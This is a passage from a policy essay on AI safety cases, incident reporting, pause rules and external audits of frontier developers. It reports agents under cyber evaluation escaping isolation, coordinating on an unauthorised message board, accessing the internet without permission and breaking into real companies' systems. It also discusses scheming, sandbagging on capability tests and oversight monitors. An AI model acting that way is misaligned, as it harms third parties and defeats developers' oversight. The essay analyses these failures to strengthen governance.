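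BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had compiled the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The work should have revealed the danger from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and according to the review it did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work.

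An independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, was supposed to catch such failures, but Haddon-Cave found that it approved the work without checking it properly. So neither the safety case's author, nor its customer, nor its outside reviewer seriously tried to prove it wrong.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would focus on finding danger rather than demonstrating safety. He wanted them to be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand, light on documents and "home-grown", meaning written by people who knew the aircraft instead of outside contractors. He also called for a military airworthiness authority independent of the people running the aircraft, and Britain set one up in 2010.

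AI developers could easily meet the home-grown requirement, since they know far more about their models than anyone else. But they may also be the most comfortable with those models, because they use them every day. Months without a disaster could reassure them, just as 30 years of flying reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod.

### How a safety case would inform an AI decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and the decision-makers, who might be a company's board or a regulator, receive the safety case and the review. The developer bears the burden of proof.

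The safety case must specify an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model, with the objective that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Its expiry condition allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software and a limited amount of further training, after which the developer needs a new safety case.

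A safety case goes further than checking that a developer has followed its own frontier AI safety framework. A compliance report can stop after showing that a model is below the capability threshold, but a safety case must also explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, which means defending the threshold itself. Anthropic's "strong argument" standard requires something similar, but sets no numerical target.

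Buhl and colleagues called their example only an illustration and expected developers to need new research to make an adequate case for more dangerous systems. Specialists from other industries have since joined the discussion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rethinking the existing sketches of AI safety cases using methods from safety-critical engineering, and tries this on a case about deceptive models and weapons capabilities.

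### Outsiders examine Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do so only if it was as good at stealth as the best humans and had situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked both abilities, though lacking either would be enough for the argument to hold.

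*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that spent about four person-months looking for defeaters, or reasons the safety case might be wrong. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the safety case authors' natural bias toward showing that it was safe.

The reviewers found that the safety case did not define severe harm, so they defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to make any decisions or had written it as a research exercise.

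The reviewers' best objection is to the premise about stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by an estimate the reviewers cite, caused at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. Ordinary checks failed to stop the update even though nobody was hiding it, and a misaligned model with the right access might also need only one bad change. The reviewers' other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss is below their $1 billion threshold.

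The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google had not shown that the model was trying its best. This matters for an argument that holds if the model lacks either of two abilities, because a model that deliberately underperformed could fail the tests for both. Failing both sets of tests would then give little more confidence than failing one.

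Google had listed some defeaters itself but did not estimate the remaining risk, give a reason to accept it, or state a level of confidence in the top claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues held the document to the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be harsh if Google meant it as research. They also used a method that one of them had helped invent. However, their CrowdStrike objection does not depend on that method, and they could raise it only because Google had published its premise about stealth.

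### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, around the time it paused training of its newest model over unexpected behaviour by AI agents. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

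*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. When the safety case is complete, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the training run.

Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check that it is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

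These rules would clearly improve on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A dissenter has a duty to look for faults, so raising one is part of the job. The requirement to reply resembles the European rail rule that a company must justify any disagreement with its assessor. Under the pause rule, a new discovery can defeat a safety case at any time, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

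*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家 [IT Home], 2026) lists the senior reviewers as the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It adds that the leaders responsible for a training run, such as heads and vice-presidents of research, should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The research reviewer could therefore be judging a safety case for which they are responsible. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring a research leader from a different project.

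The value of a veto also depends on what happens to people who use it. If three independent reviewers each wrongly objected to 10% of sound cases, together they would stop about 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³), and the company would soon press them to object less. Neither Bu nor IT之家 mentions whether the chief executive can overrule a veto.

### How sure the reviewers must be

OpenAI's guidelines, as Bu and IT之家 describe them, do not set a minimum level of confidence for safety cases. The right level depends on how bad the consequences would be if the argument were wrong.

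Let *c* be the reviewers' confidence in the argument, *r* the yearly risk of catastrophe if it is right, and *R* the risk if it is wrong. The overall risk is

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*R*.

Suppose a safety case claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument failed. If reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. At 99% confidence it is about 2 in 10,000, and at 99.9% it is close to the claimed figure. An ambitious target is therefore of little use unless reviewers are almost certain that the argument for it holds. If they aren't, they should either demand safeguards that would still work if the argument failed, which would lower the 1 in 100 figure, or admit that they are accepting a higher risk.

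Nobody knows *R* precisely for a frontier model, and the calculation has all the problems of numerical confidence. It does show why a target has to come with a confidence level. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example case with a target of 1 in 10,000, and lists the number's lack of a derivation and a confidence assessment as an open defeater. Another open defeater, which the paper rates as high, is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond. Reviewers need a rule for whether a run can continue while a defeater like that is open.

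A workable rule for a company unwilling to state a percentage would be to resolve every defeater rated high, and to have someone other than the training team assign the ratings. This would leave plenty of room for judgement, but the company's leaders could not declare a case sufficient simply because they felt confident.

### Whether any reviewer is an outsider

Everyone with a veto under the guidelines works for OpenAI, and apparently so does the author of the dissent report, who comes from another team. The auditors, who might come from outside, can check the safety case, but neither Chinese account gives them a veto. A company could still benefit greatly from internal dissent, since its staff know the system and can respond within days. But everyone involved may share the same assumptions, and most have a financial interest in the company's success.

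Internal dissent also requires staff to feel safe disagreeing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say they acted within the company's norms, and urge OpenAI to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

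The letter gives one side of a dispute and does not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for criticising a safety case. Even so, the next person asked to write a dissent report will probably think about the letter. An outside author would not depend on OpenAI for a job, but might also hesitate if they relied on it for future contracts.

### Does writing the argument down help?

The engineer Nancy Leveson and other critics argue that safety cases encourage the wrong frame of mind. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to read ambiguous results as reassuring. The document may then give decision-makers more confidence than the evidence deserves. Leveson recommends setting out to show that the system is unsafe, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument did.

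Defenders of safety cases reply that people seek confirmation with or without one. If a few executives never write down their reasoning, nobody else can find a faulty premise in it. Buhl and colleagues say one of the main benefits of safety cases for AI is that an explicit argument helps developers and third parties spot mistakes in a risk assessment.

Buhl and colleagues note that few empirical studies have measured whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The Nimrod's long, official safety case supports the critics, because it helped people keep believing what they already believed. In the defenders' favor, six people working about one day a week for three months found a serious objection to one of the central premises of Google DeepMind's safety case.

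The two cases differed mostly in who read them. The Nimrod's reviewer approved an argument it had not properly checked, while Google's reviewers tried to find flaws in theirs. A written argument is therefore worth requiring only if someone competent has the time and motive to challenge it. Four person-months is little work for a frontier developer, but it is longer than the few days or weeks that usually separate a finished model from its release. A developer that wants a serious review before release would have to give reviewers a draft while the model is still in training, and be willing to delay the release if they find a problem.

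## Incidents and experience after a decision

A safety case that passes a rigorous review can still prove wrong once people use the system. Medical device regulators expect this sometimes, so they require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after approval. AI developers also learn from use and accidents, but they have few rules about when new evidence should reopen an old decision.

### What device makers must report

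In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. When the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, the deadline is five working days.

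Reports alone don't show how common a fault is. Two hundred reports of a cracked valve could come from 2,000 patients or from 2 million, and doctors never report many of the faults they see. The FDA can therefore order a manufacturer to follow a defined group of patients after approval, sometimes as a condition of that approval. Registries can cover a whole country. Australia's registry records nearly every joint replacement there, so it can calculate failure rates. It began flagging DePuy's ASR hips in 2007, three years before the worldwide recall.

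Manufacturers start most medical device recalls, but the FDA can order one if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. It can also withdraw its approval of a device that proves unsafe. The manufacturer had to show that the device was safe to get it approved, but after approval the burden of proof is on the FDA.

### When trouble-free use counts

A good operating record can also count in a system's favour. Engineers call a component "proven in use" when its record is strong enough to replace some of the usual evidence about how its makers designed it. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, allows this only for a component with a clearly limited function. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as, or close to, the new ones, and engineers must assess any difference. They also need good reason to think someone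 would have noticed and recorded any failures.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires a record of about 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident for the most critical components. That record supports a failure rate below one in a billion hours at 70% confidence (−ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2). A million cars that each run 400 hours a year would take three years to accumulate it. Reaching 95% confidence would require about 3 billion hours.

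Frontier models fit these rules as badly as they fit rail's conditions for a reference system, and they have no clearly limited function. A long record of ordinary chatbot use can support a claim about chatbot failures in that use, but it is weak evidence about how the same model will behave when it works for days on hacking tasks.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks, to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. Agents running on the models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part.

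OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An absence of incidents in ChatGPT would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same model would behave in the tests.

The first warning signs appeared about two months before the breach. The table draws on OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

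| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
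| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its models |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and traced the attack to its models |

OpenAI was relying on isolation to make the evaluations safe. By late May a team had seen evidence that the isolation had failed, which was enough to show that something was wrong without another test. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they treated the outage as a security fault to repair, when it was also evidence about how the models behaved.

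The staff on call on 27 June did know about the message board, but they apparently thought they needed a reason to stop the evaluation and did not have one. If the default had been to stop, they would have had to justify continuing.

OpenAI's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations. The company had used them mainly on the work it considered riskiest, and according to Constantin, its chief scientist explained that it had underestimated this model. The reasoning was circular, because the evaluation was meant to find out what the model could do. Until the results are in, a developer should choose safeguards for the test by assuming that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

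OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be too optimistic, because it had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue.

### What OpenAI paused, and why it resumed

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never paused development over safety before. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

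The finding about Astra's cyber abilities was a second reason for the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

On 26 August the largest run was still on hold while OpenAI looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August and announced the restart on 1 September. Its stated reason was that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had described these as including stronger isolation from the internet, stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

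The security changes are the strongest part of this case, because engineers can check directly whether a network is isolated. The evidence about the models' behaviour is weaker, because OpenAI based the traps that Astra never fell for on the Hugging Face incident and accepts that future incidents may not resemble it. OpenAI also doesn't say in its announcements how much evidence of alignment it required or who approved the restart, so outsiders can't tell whether the run met a standard or the company just became comfortable with it.

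The board's Safety and Security Committee might have provided a check. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier isolation failures or had any role in the decisions before the breach.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Meta then disclosed a similar intrusion. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) links it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside evaluator whose test environment Anthropic had also been using.

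### Rules for reopening a decision

For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the apparent default of 27 June. The monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a run could continue for about an hour before staff pause it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the attack on Hugging Face happened within 13 hours, so a pause after one hour could have prevented most of it.

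The rule still depends on the people who judge the alert. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A second person could check each dismissal before the work continues.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows slower reporting. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It must also discuss how the changes affect overall risk and make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase that risk.

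These duties make it harder for Anthropic to weaken a safeguard quietly, but disclosure can be slow. Reports may come six months apart, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic could change a safeguard just after one report's cut-off date and disclose it almost seven months later. The next report also reviews some decisions about internal use. If new information makes one of them look unreasonable, the policy does not require Anthropic to reverse it.

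OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company's risk assessments to draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI must also keep a list of conditions that would undermine its judgement, but a rule for reopening decisions also needs to specify what the company must do when one of those conditions occurs. OpenAI's September guidelines for training provide this with their rule for pausing runs.

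The EU's Code of Practice has a broader trigger. Developers must update their risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting a risk. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, even when they involve a similar model rather than the developer's own. A rule like this would have required Anthropic to search its past tests, which it did voluntarily in July.

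A complete rule would also set a deadline, name someone who must stop the work, and set the standard for restarting before the pause begins. Under such a rule, one confirmed case of forbidden internet access in May would have stopped OpenAI's evaluations until someone could explain it. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It remained one of the leading developers, which weakens the objection that constant stoppages would make research impossible.

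After the July incidents, Anthropic similarly paused outside cyber evaluations until the evaluators had agreed to new practices, such as checking that each task is solvable. That check is sensible because, in OpenAI's tests, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that none of its models had ever solved. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic had maintained that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

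### What a quiet year can show

Experience can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI gave its agents separate tasks and meant to keep most of them isolated, but the incident showed that hundreds of them could pool their work. An absence of incidents is much less informative, especially about rare catastrophes.

Suppose someone thinks a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to 49.8% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9999)). A catastrophe would raise it to 99%, but the harm would already have happened.

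Near misses are more useful because they are more common. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the higher risk would imply about one near miss a year and the lower risk about one a century. A year without a near miss would then reduce the probability that the higher risk is correct to about 27%. The ratio of 100 is invented and nobody knows the real one for AI, but developers could start to estimate it if they recorded near misses consistently.

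Developers also have to notice incidents. Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and even a 10% sample would probably have missed them all.

Other developers can't learn from incidents that a company keeps to itself. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing. According to Willison (2026), Google knew this in July but disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google's reason for not disclosing it sooner was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. That reason alone would not excuse a device manufacturer,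 which must report even a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said nothing for weeks about an earlier episode that closely resembled the Hugging Face incident. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty may not cover a model that was never on the market, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

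Even a complete record of incidents helps only if the developer can act on it. OpenAI could stop its evaluations and quarantine the research model's weights. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop distributing them, but it can't take back existing copies, add monitoring to them or find out who has them. DePuy could do more than that about its hip implants, because surgeons stopped using them and doctors could call in patients who already had one.

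Suppose there is a 5% chance that use will reveal a serious danger in a model. If the developer can withdraw the model a month after release, people face the danger for one month. If the developer publishes the weights, people face it for as long as they use them, say 24 months. To keep the expected exposure the same, the chance of such a danger would have to be about 0.2%. The evidence for publishing weights therefore has to be much stronger than the evidence for offering the same model on the developer's own servers.

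## Review and audit by outsiders

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past test runs and found three break-ins by Claude models but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. The transcripts showed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

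### Three things an outsider can check

An outsider can ask whether a company followed its procedure, whether its facts are right, and whether its evidence justifies its conclusion. Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 shows how the answers can differ. A reviewer checking procedure could have confirmed that the survey took place and that the right officials saw the result. A reviewer checking facts would have noticed that one of the 16 respondents never gave the answer Anthropic recorded. Even with that error corrected, the evidence would not have justified the conclusion, because 15 people answering "below 50%" could not show that the risk was very low.

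Existing reviews cover these questions unevenly.

| Review | Did the company follow its procedure? | Are its facts right? | Is its conclusion justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance review of Anthropic | Yes | Only facts about procedure | No |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Not required | In part | Yes |
| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | No | In part, for AI research ability | METR gave its own view |
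| METR's 2026 pilot at four developers | No | In part, for AI agents used inside the companies | METR gave its own view |

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company kept the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late or never reached the board, but does not judge whether the risk was acceptable.

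External review of the Risk Reports goes further, but it is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge whether the second condition is met. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

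The condition about the model is open to interpretation. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on future models and believed its latest released model fell short. It could therefore argue that its next report covers no model that triggers a compulsory review. That argument would be awkward, because its plan for reaching the threshold includes outside review of Risk Reports regardless of how much it redacts.

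Anthropic selects the reviewer after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must know how those tests can mislead. The organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic adds that a reviewer's success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

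The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic removes only what it must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make their decision before the board receives the report, a model could be in use for five weeks before the reviewer comments. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board and the trust begin theirs.

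Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the redactions are reasonable. They can criticise Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the policy does not require Anthropic to answer them, whereas a European rail company must justify in writing any disagreement with its assessor.

### METR's first reviews

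METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports before any rule required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned Claude models contributing to a catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on both the redacted draft and an unredacted one containing material the public could not see. However, METR was critiquing Anthropic's argument rather than building its own, so it could have missed a danger that Anthropic had not considered.

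METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic showed METR five passages left out of the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR again agreed that the risk was low, though it was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision.

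METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In its updated review, METR agreed with four of the five claims it judged, including the claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research in every field was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be the first field to become dangerous.

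METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey by acknowledging the respondent who never answered directly and explaining that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. These changes made the description more accurate but added no evidence, and METR still considered the evidence inadequate.

METR started this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about three months after people began using Opus 4.6. Its conclusion relied partly on the model's record in public use, which a reviewer deciding before the release would not have had. METR's agreement is therefore reassuring about the model, but it does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time of release.

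METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR tested internal models and could see their written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. By contrast, in the review of the February Risk Report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

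### The August 2026 Risk Report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and its comments changed none of METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers with this kind of access can find weak reasoning, but they can't check facts against records they haven't seen.

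METR saw the private report and extensive internal data for the section on automated research, so it could compare what Anthropic believed with what the company told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

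Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so a reviewer who checked only for accuracy might have approved it. But Anthropic's threshold centers on a doubling in the pace of progress, and readers would interpret "not yet" very differently if they knew that the estimate was uncertain and put the increase at almost twofold.

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its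 threshold, but the timing alone does not show that METR's work influenced the decision.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. But it writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it to find out.

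### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff would work in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Losing the veto is an improvement, because a company that can block a whole review can hide that a reviewer disagreed.

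METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much access can matter. METR (2026) based its first observations, recorded on 23 September, on using the model through Anthropic's programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. When Anthropic released the model on 9 November, METR directed readers to the broader study for its view of research at Anthropic, because that study used much more internal information. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the September work, but METR approved the final text.

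Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude current relationships of this kind, but not ordinary friendships.

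METR's lack of authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic granted it access voluntarily and METR can't stop a release. The evidence on its independence is mixed. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold earlier than the company acknowledged. But it has also agreed in each review that the risk was low or very low. A sound reviewer would agree if the risk really was low, but a reviewer who was too sympathetic might also agree.

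One way to test outside reviewers would be to insert errors into a private report and count how many they catch. Testers already do something similar with safeguards. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. These findings are stronger evidence of METR's usefulness than its agreement that the risk is low.

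Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture may be harder to classify than METR, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. A finding that damaged Claude's reputation would also harm Accenture, even if it owned no shares in Anthropic.

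### Proposals for deeper audits

In the 2025 paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party should assess whether a developer follows its own framework. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of this review, which differ in who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how much becomes public and whether the findings affect development or release. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to create security risks, add costs and sometimes damage reputations.

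A compliance review is more useful when the framework is precise. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it lacked specific safeguards, and a reviewer could check whether it kept that promise. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, so a reviewer might only be able to confirm that the right executive considered them sufficient. A company with vague rules would pass more easily than one with strict rules, so a compliance review should also report which important commitments are too vague to check.

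Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. It resembles the best outside testing that developers already allow.
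- **Level 2** also examines the organisation, and auditors rely less on what the company tells them because they have more access to internal information.
- **Level 3** requires enough access over a longer period to make serious deception by the company difficult.
- **Level 4** adds continuous verification that could support an international treaty, where each side may expect the other to cheat.

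Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two highest levels need methods that do not yet exist. METR's review of the misalignment section fits within Level 1. Its November study is closer to Level 2 because it used internal data on the company as a whole.

The levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is. A Level 2 audit could conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, while a Level 1 audit could find no problem with the same model because the auditor saw less. A company that advertised the level of its audit without the auditor's conclusion would tell the public very little about whether its model is safe.

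### Hiring auditors before the standards exist

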